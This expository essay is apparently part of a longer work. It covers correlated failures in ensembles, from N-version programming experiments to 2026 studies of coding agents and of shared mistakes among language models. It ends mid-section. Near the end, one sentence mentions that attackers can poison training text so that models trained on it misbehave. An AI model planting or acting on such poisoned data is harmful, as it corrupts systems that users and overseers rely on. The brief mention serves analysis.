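Some ensembles predict a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, and average their members' estimates. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived a simple rule for these. If *t* is the true value, *y* is one member's estimate and *m* is the average of all the estimates, then

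(*m* − *t*)² = average of (*y* − *t*)² − average of (*y* − *m*)²

The left-hand side is the ensemble's squared error. The first term on the right is the average squared error of the members, and the second measures how much they disagree. The rule follows from writing each member's error, *y* − *t*, as (*y* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*), squaring it, and averaging over the members. The cross term disappears because the members' differences from their average add to zero. The rule also holds for weighted averages whose weights are positive and add to one.

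The table applies it to two sets of estimates when the true temperature is 20 degrees.

| Estimates | Average squared error of members | Disagreement | Squared error of the average | Squared error of the best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 22, 22 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 21, 24, 27 | 22 | 6 | 16 | 1 |

Disagreement can't be negative, so the average is never worse than the typical member, and it is better whenever the members disagree. Majority voting has no such guarantee. In ensemble 1 above, every member was right half the time, but the vote was right only a quarter of the time.

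The ensemble is not guaranteed to do as well as its best member. It beats that member only when the disagreement is larger than the gap between the average member's squared error and the best member's. In the table's first row the gap is 4 and the disagreement is 8, so the ensemble beats its best member. In the second row the gap is 21 and the disagreement is only 6, so the ensemble does worse, because all three estimates are too high and averaging cannot remove an error they share.

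Pairwise correlation is more useful here than it is for votes, because the square of an average contains only products of two errors at a time. If *n* members have equal squared errors *v*, no tendency to guess too high or too low overall, and a correlation *c* between the errors of each pair, the squared error of their average is

*v*[*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*]

With a correlation of 0.47, three members reduce the squared error by 35 per cent, and adding more cannot bring the reduction above 53 per cent.

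Making an ensemble's members disagree more can also make each of them less accurate. Krogh and Vedelsby trained ensembles of five small neural networks on 200 examples of a simple function. They withheld a different 40 examples from each network to increase disagreement, but the ensembles' error was the same as when every network trained on all 200. In other set-ups, withholding examples sometimes helped and sometimes did harm.

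## Why separately written programs still fail together

Software engineers were combining separately written programs long before anyone combined language models. They hoped the programs would fail independently, but independent development does not guarantee this. Development is independent if the programmers do not see or discuss one another's work. Failures are independent, like the errors of Condorcet's voters, if one program's failure does not change the chance that another fails. A manager can make development independent by keeping the teams apart, but cannot directly control which inputs their programs get wrong.

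### N-version programming

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, a document stating what the program must do. A computer runs all the versions on every input and takes the majority's output. If failures were independent, two versions that each fail on one input in a thousand would fail together on one in a million.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, list several early uses of the technique. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when two programs disagreed. Some advocates suggested that projects could skip elaborate development methods and order their versions by mail from hobbyists.

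Keeping teams apart can make mistakes in the requirements harder to catch. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that Boeing decided against separate versions for its 777 because separation would have restricted communication between software and system engineers.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program receives up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane and checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then determines whether to launch an interceptor. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs, nearly all of them intermediate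 results, was wrong.

Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives the expected number as 127 if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

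One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 tests, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of those and 613 others. If the two had failed independently, they would be expected to fail together on less than one test. Being taught at the same university cannot explain this overlap, and in a preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that all the shared faults involved programs from both universities.

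Some of the mistakes came from overlooked geometric cases. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of their code differed, but the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers.

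The programmers were students, which critics could object to, but Knight and Leveson point out that the most experienced real-time programmer among them, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the common mistakes. The experiment covers one small program, and they conclude only that N-version systems may be less reliable than independence would predict, not that such systems are useless.

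### Why hard inputs are enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separately written programs fail together if some inputs are harder than others, even when the programmers share no habits.

They define the difficulty of an input as the share of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on it. On an input of difficulty *θ*, two separately written programs both fail with probability *θ*². To find how often they fail together overall, we have to average *θ*² over all inputs. The average of a square is always the square of the average plus the variance, which measures how widely the values spread, so

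chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The square of the average is what independence would give. Suppose that one input in ten is hard.

| Inputs | Share of inputs | Chance that one version fails | Chance that two versions both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 21% | 4.41% |
| All | 100% | 3% | 0.45% |

The average difficulty is 3 per cent, and its square is 0.09 per cent. The variance is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.18², or 0.36 per cent. They add up to 0.45 per cent, five times the rate expected if the programs failed independently.

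The programs fail independently on any particular input, but if we know only that one version has failed, the input is more likely to be a hard one. Hard inputs account for 2.1 percentage points of the 3 per cent failure rate, so after one failure the chance that the input is hard rises from 10 to 70 per cent. The chance that another version fails on the same input rises from 3 to 15 per cent.

Failures are therefore independent only if every input is equally hard, which is true of hardly any real task. This applies even to reliable programs, because the result depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs, not on its average. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, each version fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five versions would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the spread of difficulty they consider plausible, it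 takes 17 versions to reach that level. As in the earlier examples of shared causes, inputs on which more than half of all versions fail set a minimum failure rate that adding versions cannot reduce.

The theory explains why joint failures are common, but engineers cannot easily use it to predict them. Littlewood and colleagues point out that measuring an input's difficulty would require many separately written versions, which a real project does not have. The formula also gives an average over all the pairs that people might write, so a particular pair could do much better or much worse.

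### Different methods, different difficulties

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the versions come from the same process, so that an input is equally hard for each of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. An input can then be hard under one method and easy under another. For methods A and B,

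chance that both fail = (average difficulty for A) × (average difficulty for B) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two versions could in principle fail together less often than if they failed independently.

Suppose that methods A and B each find a different tenth of the inputs hard, with the same failure rates as before. The two versions both fail 0.21 per cent of the time on the 20 per cent of inputs that are hard for one method, and 0.01 per cent of the time on the rest, for an average of 0.05 per cent. The average would be 0.09 per cent if the versions failed independently, and 0.45 per cent if both were written by the same method.

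Negative covariance remains mostly a theoretical possibility. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the 1986 data show a positive correlation, and the one negative example came from a rather contrived experiment. They see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project. A more realistic hope is that different methods reduce the covariance.

Using different methods clearly helps when one working version is enough. A nuclear reactor can have two shutdown programs, either of which can stop it, so the protection fails only if both do. The effect on a majority vote is less predictable, and variety can make the vote worse even when each version is as reliable as before. Suppose three versions written by the same method all fail on the same 10 per cent of inputs. A majority vote among them also fails on 10 per cent. If three versions written by different methods each fail on 10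 per cent, but each pair fails together on a separate 5 per cent, then every failure involves exactly two versions and the vote fails on 15 per cent.

### AI agents write the same program

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing, running and correcting code. They gave 23 models, run in five agent systems, the original specification word for word and asked each model to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 12 produced no program, 5 crashed immediately and 4 gave a wrong answer in the 200 acceptance tests. The other 48 were then tested on a million random inputs.

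The table compares the two experiments. The averages for 1986 follow from the counts that Knight and Leveson published.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Joint failures expected by chance | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
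| Average failures of a vote of three | 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs had 3.7 times as many joint failures as expected, instead of ten times, but this ratio makes them look more independent than they are. One very bad program accounts for about three quarters of the expected 115, because it fails so often that many of its failures would coincide with others by chance. Among the 13 Pascal programs, which do not include it, chance predicts about 3 joint failures and there were 419. Voting also helped less than it did in 1986, when a vote of three cut the average number of failures by a factor of 19.

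Most of the joint failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (−4, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 1) form a wide, flat triangle. A circle of radius 4 contains all three, but the circle through them has a radius of 8.5. A program with this mistake therefore wrongly reports that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 5.

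Changing the programming language did not prevent the mistake. There were 419 joint failures within each language. Of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. So did 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems, or 55 per cent, compared with 65 per cent of pairs from the same system.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Their own analysis of the code only partly supports this, because they classify the circle mistake as a programming error. The specification is ambiguous about angles, and some programs used a formula there that is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Students had much the same trouble with cosines 40 years earlier, which suggests that the task itself is part of the difficulty. The models may also have learned the same wrong method. Ghanem (2026),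 in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, notes that models from different companies can share training data, which would increase the covariance.

### Why 419 failures remain

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted a failure whenever at least two were wrong. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419.

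The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A group of three fails on those inputs if it contains at least two of the 18, as 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups do. That gives an average of 419 × 5,406 / 17,296 = 131 failures per group, so these inputs account for nearly all the failures that remain after voting.

| Average failures per million inputs | Single program | Vote of three |
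|---|---|---|
| On the 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
| On all other inputs | 230 | almost 0 |

Voting therefore removed nearly all the failures that programs did not share, but only a sixth of the shared ones. The worst program, for example, failed on the 419 shared inputs and on 10,050 others. Any two partners outvote it on the 10,050, but if one of them also made the circle mistake, the vote still fails on all 419 shared inputs.

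This result is only partly relevant to the test of a limited worst case. Voting protects a user against picking a very poor program, which may matter a lot to someone who cannot tell the programs apart. But the test concerns how bad a failure is, not how many failures the unluckiest user suffers. The experiment counts a wrong intermediate value the same as an unnecessary missile launch, so it cannot show whether voting makes the worst failure less serious. A vote can still return a wrong answer on the 419 inputs, and nothing limits the consequences.

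Having more programs vote would reduce these failures, because fewer than half of the 48 programs made the circle mistake. On the 419 inputs, 31 per cent of three-program groups fail, compared with 27 per cent of five-program groups. A vote of all 48 would get all 419 right, by 30 to 18. But if 30 programs had made the mistake instead of 18, that vote would get them all wrong.

Voting did no better than the best single programs, since 27 programs never failed. These include all 11 OpenAI Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests, so three programs from Codex alone would have done better than most mixed groups. But a user would have to know in advance which programs to trust. A program with the circle mistake has a 92 per cent chance of passing 200 random tests. About 7,000 tests would expose it 95 per cent of the time, if the tester has a reliable source of correct answers.

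Even the 27 may not be perfect. After a million tests without a failure, we can be 99 per cent confident only that a program fails less than about five times in a million. Airliner controls must meet a target of around one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently at such low failure rates.

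### Twelve models and 224 problems

Both of these experiments used a single specification, which contains some awkward geometry. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 language models on 224 programming contest problems. For each problem, every model wrote five solutions for each combination of five programming languages and three instruction styles, one of which asked for unconventional solutions. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and took votes among the rest.

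The main measure is the share of the possible gain that a vote achieves. The possible gain is how much the vote would improve on its average member if failures were independent. If the possible gain is 10 percentage points and the actual gain is 4, the share is 0.4. Votes of three versions achieved a share of 0.43, and votes of five achieved 0.44. When all the versions came from one model, the shares dropped to 0.27 and 0.24.

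Changing the model mattered most. All 12 models gained more from votes of three with other models than from votes with further copies of their own work. Versions in one programming language achieved 0.37 of the possible gain, and versions in mixed languages achieved 0.44. The style of instruction made even less difference, so asking a model to be creative helped less than asking another model.

The gains from voting were small in absolute terms. The average program passed every test for its problem 88 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a vote of three and 91 per cent for a vote of five. Votes of five from a single model scored higher, at 94 per cent, because strong models had more programs left after the basic tests and so supplied more of the single-model groups.

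The comparison with independence treats all the tests within a category as equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes the vote look worse, as Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts. Nogueira and colleagues reduce the problem by analysing ordinary tests separately from edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, but some variation must remain within each category. The drop from 0.44 for mixed models to 0.27 for a single model is better evidence that similar models share weaknesses, because the same variation in difficulty affects both figures.

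Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same basic mistake. The task was to decide whether values on a grid were connected, and these programs relied on overall quantities, such as the grid's size, instead of the values' positions. As with the programmers who forgot the 180-degree case, one misunderstanding produced different failures in different code. A vote can correct such mistakes if the programs fail on different inputs. On inputs that expose the misunderstanding more directly, the same programs might all fail.

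The study's problems date from 2021, so some models may have seen solutions during training. The study also excluded problems that were too easy or too hard for most models, and it did not include the largest models available. Contest problems are short and precise, which Nogueira and colleagues think favours independence. Ambiguous requirements in ordinary software could make programs fail together more often.

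### Whether the vote is worth having

The two 2026 studies draw different conclusions from compatible results. Ron and colleagues call N-version programming with coding agents a useful engineering strategy. Nogueira and colleagues advise developers to test the strongest single model before paying for several versions.

Much of the difference comes from the standard of comparison. Voting does better than an average program in both studies. It removed two thirds of the failures in the repetition of the 1986 experiment. In the contest problems, a vote of five reduced the share of unsolved cases from 12 to 9 per cent, or by a quarter. These reductions are not directly comparable, because Ron and colleagues count failures on individual inputs, while Nogueira and colleagues count a problem as unsolved if the program fails even one test.

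Voting does not beat the best single member in either case. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 97 per cent when their programs voted, but GPT-OSS alone reached 98 per cent. A developer who can test the programs thoroughly would therefore do better to use the best one. Voting is more useful when good tests are scarce and a bad choice would have serious consequences, although that is also when a shared mistake is hardest to notice. Thomas (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, hopes for further research before anyone claims that the technique is good enough for safety applications.

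## How often different AI models make the same mistakes

Writing programs is only a small part of what language models do. Researchers can make much larger comparisons with exam questions, because they can give hundreds of models the same thousands of questions and mark the answers automatically.

Two models can be wrong on the same question without giving the same wrong answer. Error correlation measures only whether they are wrong together, but the result of a vote also depends on whether their wrong answers match, because wrong answers that differ are easier to outvote.

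### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, where 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if models picked at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

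Even models with nothing in common would choose the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts, because some wrong options look more plausible than others. Comparing pairs of models with each other is therefore more informative than comparing each pair with chance.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement on wrong answers was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 8 points higher for two with the same basic architecture. On HELM, agreement rose by 5 or 6 points for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy, but was only about 2 points higher for models from the same company. More accurate models therefore tended to agree on wrong answers even when they came from different companies.

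On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both missed about 22 per cent of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. An ensemble that included both would in effect count one model's answers twice.

Accurate models also agree more often simply because they are more often right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with

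similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 70 per cent of questions with four options. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on the right answer 49 per cent of the time and on a wrong one 3 per cent of the time, a total of 52 per cent. If they actually agree on 76 per cent, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. The full version of the measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.

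Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both tests, the more accurate models were more similar. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend. Mistakes in the answer key might explain part of it. Where the key is wrong, good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. Such questions make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors.

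### What a different family is worth

People who build ensembles often try to make them diverse by choosing models from different companies or families. Chen measured how much this reduced error correlation among 15 models current in mid-2026. On a mixture of fairly easy tests, the average correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

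Even a larger reduction in correlation may remove few shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked 15 models from five families to judge whether claims were true, then counted the false claims that both models in a pair accepted. They took verdicts from the models' text and from probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

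The number of shared errors depends on both the models' accuracy and their correlation. If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their correlation is 0.36, both accept the same 9.8 per cent. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, at a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 8.2 per cent. But if the replacement accepts 25 per cent of false claims, the figure is 9.5 per cent, which removes most of the benefit. Gorbett and colleagues found that the share accepted by both models ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent between individual pairs, so family was a poor guide to which pairs to choose.

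Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so

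effective votes = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*c*] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With this correlation, the number cannot exceed 1/*c*, or about 2.6, however many models vote. The formula is derived from the rule for averaging correlated estimates and gives the number of independent models whose average would be equally steady. Pairwise correlations do not determine the result of a vote, so the figure is only a rough guide for votes.

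The models' vote was right 72 per cent of the time. Kohli calculates that it would have been right about 94 per cent of the time if the models had erred independently, and attributes only 7 per cent of the shortfall to some questions being harder than others. However, Kohli judged difficulty by how much people disagreed about a question. Questions that are easy for people can be hard for every model, so difficulty may explain more of the shortfall than Kohli estimates.

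### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen counted the questions that every model in a collection got wrong. The results cover 67 models in mathematics (including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), 18 in programming and 52 in multiple-choice science.

| Questions | Every model wrong | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder competition mathematics | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
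| Programming contests | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| Graduate-level science, no options given | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

For the first mathematics test, the Gaussian copula predicts about 7 such problems, but there were 17, about 2.5 times as many. The counts are small enough that if the answer key were wrong on five of the 17 problems, β would drop from 5.2 to 3.6 per cent.

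The two science results come from the same set of questions. Without options, the models' average accuracy fell from 66 to 51 per cent, and there were now some questions that no model could answer. Some of the difference could come from marking, because a panel of five language models marked the open answers, but guessing among the options probably caused much of it. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance of all of them being wrong would be 0.75⁵², or about three in ten million. With enough models, at least one nearly always picks the right option by luck, which lowers β without making a vote more accurate.

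Larger multiple-choice tests do contain questions that every model misses. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 older models on the roughly 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro and found 160 that all of them missed, which gives a β of about 1.3 per cent. Chen's zero is compatible with a rate like this, because a sample of 130 questions would contain no such question about one time in six.

Giving models answer options does not help if they share a misconception instead of guessing. Kohli's test had only three options, and all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. On 29 of those, all nine gave the same wrong answer. If they had chosen at random between the two wrong options, all nine would have agreed only about once in 256 tries. The models shared a bias towards reporting contradictions where most people saw none, which accounted for about half of their mistakes on the 51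 items.

Faulty questions can also inflate β. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, and every model got the same five wrong. One depended on a document that the models had not seen, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point that legal scholars dispute. The correct answers to the other two were "both" and "none of the above", which models tend not to choose.

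Shared judgements matter even when no one combines the models' answers by vote. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank real CVs and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the rankings were independent, about one applicant in 300 would get no interview from any firm. In the simulation, about one in five got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so this is not a rate of shared error. But applying to more firms improved an applicant's chance of an interview much less than it would have if the rankings were independent.

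### Whether a vote beats the best member

In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim formed every possible group of three from three sets of models and compared each group's vote with its best member.

| Test | Models | Groups of three | Vote beats best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 30 | 4,060 | 404 (9.95%) |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 22 | 1,540 | 72 (4.68%) |
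| MuSiQue (facts from several documents) | 20 | 1,140 | 7 (0.61%) |

In every group, another member was right on at least one question that the best member missed, but the group's vote was usually less accurate than the best member alone. The average gap was 3.7, 2.7 and 7.1 percentage points on the three tests. On MuSiQue, which has open answers, Donghwan Kim counted the group as right if at least two members were right. This count requires the answer key, so it is a diagnostic and could not be used as a vote in practice.

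The percentages describe these sets of models and could be quite different for others. The groups also overlap. Each of the 30 models on MMLU-Pro belongs to 406 groups, so one outstanding model could outscore the vote in all of them.

Larger ensembles show the same pattern. The table includes the five-member ensembles that Tieman and Markou chose for diversity, each scored on its most common answer.

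| Ensemble | Average member | Vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models, Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| 9 models, sentence pairs (Kohli) | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| 5 models, ten tests (Tieman and Markou) | 65.5% | 78.1% | 84.7% |

Each vote is clearly better than the average member, but only Kohli's matches the best member, which it leads by two questions in a thousand. On two other sets of questions, Kohli's vote scored 77.7 and 88.7 per cent, while the best member scored 84.2 and 91.2 per cent. Kohli points out that an earlier study in favour of panels had compared them with the average model.

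Manrique and colleagues blame correlated errors for their result. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but they conclude that no rule for combining the answers could recover these correct answers without marked examples. That goes beyond their evidence, because they tested only an equal vote, which gave Command R (right 57.7 per cent of the time) as much influence as Gemini 3.1 Pro (90.5 per cent).

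Other rules can do better than an equal vote when members differ in quality. *Diversity Matters* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Taking the most confident member's answer beat majority voting on all six question sets, especially where members' accuracy varied widely. But in Kohli's tests, established methods, including weighting votes by accuracy, recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to correlated errors, even with the correct answers available to set the weights.

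Routers did not close the gap in Chen's tests either. On the mixture of easier questions, the best model was right 90.1 per cent of the time and a simple trained router 90.6 per cent, but the difference was well within the noise. Two trained routers with more sophisticated designs did worse than the best model. Chen also had GPT-5-mini choose a model for each question, using a summary of every model's strengths, and it chose the best single model every time.

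### The case for mixing models

The poor results for diverse ensembles come partly from how researchers measure diversity. One measure that Donghwan Kim examined is the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong. If errors are independent, two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time score 19 per cent on this measure, while two that are each right 60 per cent of the time score 64 per cent, so the weaker pair looks much more diverse. Across groups of three models, the ranking by this measure was almost identical to the ranking by average error rate, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, so choosing the most "diverse" models would mostly mean choosing inaccurate ones.

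Among groups of models with similar best and average accuracy, the vote tended to do better when members were wrong together less often. The rank correlation between joint errors and the vote's gain was −0.40 on MMLU-Pro and −0.52 on TruthfulQA, but weak and uncertain on MuSiQue. The correlation is partly arithmetic, because joint errors are a term in the formula for a three-model vote.

In a more direct comparison using six models with accuracies from 74 to 86.5 per cent, Chen tested a mixed ensemble of three answers from different models against three answers from the best model. The error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the best one. The mixed ensemble was more accurate in all 60 random divisions of the data, by 1 to 5 percentage points and by 2.7 on average. On a mathematics test where the models' errors were more correlated, the gain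 was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

Tieman and Markou looked for a kind of difference between models that would predict separate failures. Their measure uses file compression, which shortens a text by exploiting repeated patterns. Two replies that share phrases and structure can be compressed into less space together than separately. For example, two jokes with the same set-up would compress well together, but two answers with the same meaning and different layouts might not.

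Replies can also compress well together just because they use the same characters or have similar lengths. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou randomly shuffled the contents of each reply, which keeps its length and characters but destroys their order. They measured the shuffled replies in the same way and removed from the original score whatever the shuffled version predicted. The remaining score reflects how the models order and structure their text. The correction was needed because without it, pairs that seemed more different shared slightly more wrong answers rather than fewer.

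Tieman and Markou interpret the corrected score as a sign of how differently two models produce their answers. They infer this from finished text, because the process is hidden. On all ten tests, which used unrelated questions, pairs whose replies differed more by this score shared fewer wrong answers, after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22, and weaker with some other compression programs.

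The benefit carried over to majority votes, where the most diverse ensembles gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than random ensembles of similar accuracy. On net, correct answers made up about two thirds of the difference, and questions without a majority made up the rest. Wrong answers fell on every test, but correct answers also fell on the hardest one, Humanity's Last Exam, from 12.4 to 11.2 per 100. Tieman and Markou chose these ensembles using only replies to ordinary prompts, so a user could apply the method without questions that have known answers.

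### The best model or several

These results are compatible. The choice between using the best model and using several depends on whether the user can identify the best one, how close the others come to it, and how serious a wrong answer would be.

In his main figures, Donghwan Kim assumes that the user already knows which member is best on the questions being scored. When he picked the best member on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, votes beat it more often, but still in only 16, 13 and 3 per cent of groups. Tieman and Markou also picked the best member on separate questions, and it still beat the vote by 6.6 percentage points. Users can therefore often find a model that beats the vote by testing the members on a sample of marked questions from the same test.

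Choosing the best model is harder when the marked questions come from a different source. In Kohli's tests, Qwen3-32B was best on one set of sentence pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another, although the task was the same. Small samples also make the choice harder. With 305 questions, Manrique and colleagues could identify Gemini 3.1 Pro as the most accurate model but could not rank the next three. In such cases, a vote among the models guards against choosing a poor one, as it did with separately written programs.

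How evenly matched the models were explains much of the disagreement between Chen's positive result and the negative ones. Chen's six models were fairly close in accuracy, whereas the 15 in the Colombian test ranged from 58 to 91 per cent. A vote among the four strongest, which were all above 85 per cent, would have been a fairer test of combining models. But if Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues are right about accurate models, the strongest models are also the most likely to make the same mistakes, even though they are the best ones to combine in other respects.

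Accuracy may also be the wrong goal, because an ensemble can be less accurate than its best member and still give fewer wrong answers. Tieman and Markou's best member answered 84.7% of questions correctly and about 15.3% incorrectly. A strict majority vote, which gives an answer only when at least three of the five members agree, answered 72.4% correctly and 11.4% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the remaining 16%.

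The vote lost about three right answers for each wrong one it avoided. That is a bad trade for a quiz player, but a pharmacist might accept it, since passing three extra questions to a colleague could be much less harmful than one wrong dose. However, the best single model in the ensemble could also decline to answer when unsure, and it might avoid as many wrong answers while losing fewer right ones.

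## What shared training data does to an ensemble

Kim and colleagues found that accurate models from different companies tend to agree on wrong answers. One possible reason is that the models learned from the same material. A language model usually learns in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, it learns a particular task or style from a much smaller set of examples. Models can share material at either stage.

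### How data links failures

Shared training data most simply leads models to make the same mistake when the sources contain a falsehood or a gap. If most web pages give the wrong birth year for a composer, models of every design will tend to learn it. If a law changed last month and no model was trained on anything written since, they will all describe the old law.

Accurate training data can also mislead a model. Suppose nearly every photograph of a cow in a training set shows grass. A classifier can score well by recognising grass, but it will miss a cow on a beach. Another classifier with a different architecture may learn the same shortcut, because the shortcut works equally well for both on the training photographs.

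Language models seem to learn much the same regularities from text, whatever their architecture. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 snapshots of models during training. Three factors explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in the probabilities that models gave to words: how common a word is, how often it follows the words just before it, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the passage. When small models with three different architectures trained on the same text, their word probabilities soon correlated at 0.93 or more. This suggests that a new architecture alone does little to change what a model learns from a given text. It is not evidence of shared errors, because these regularities are mostly sound.

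An attacker can deliberately cause models to fail together by publishing text that makes any model trained on it misbehave. A model trained on another model's output can also inherit that model's mistakes, including some that appear in no original source.

The equivalent in a composite is a flaw in a whole batch of fibres. Suppose the fibres' strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but a worn part in the factory then nicks every fibre so that none can bear more than 0.3. In a bundle that shares its load equally, the weakest 30 per cent still break one after another, but the remaining 70 per cent then snap together because the flaw has removed the differences in their strength.

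The nick weakens the bundle under every load, but a shared falsehood weakens an ensemble only on the questions it affects. The wrong birth year, for example, matters only when someone asks about that composer.

### Varying the data on purpose

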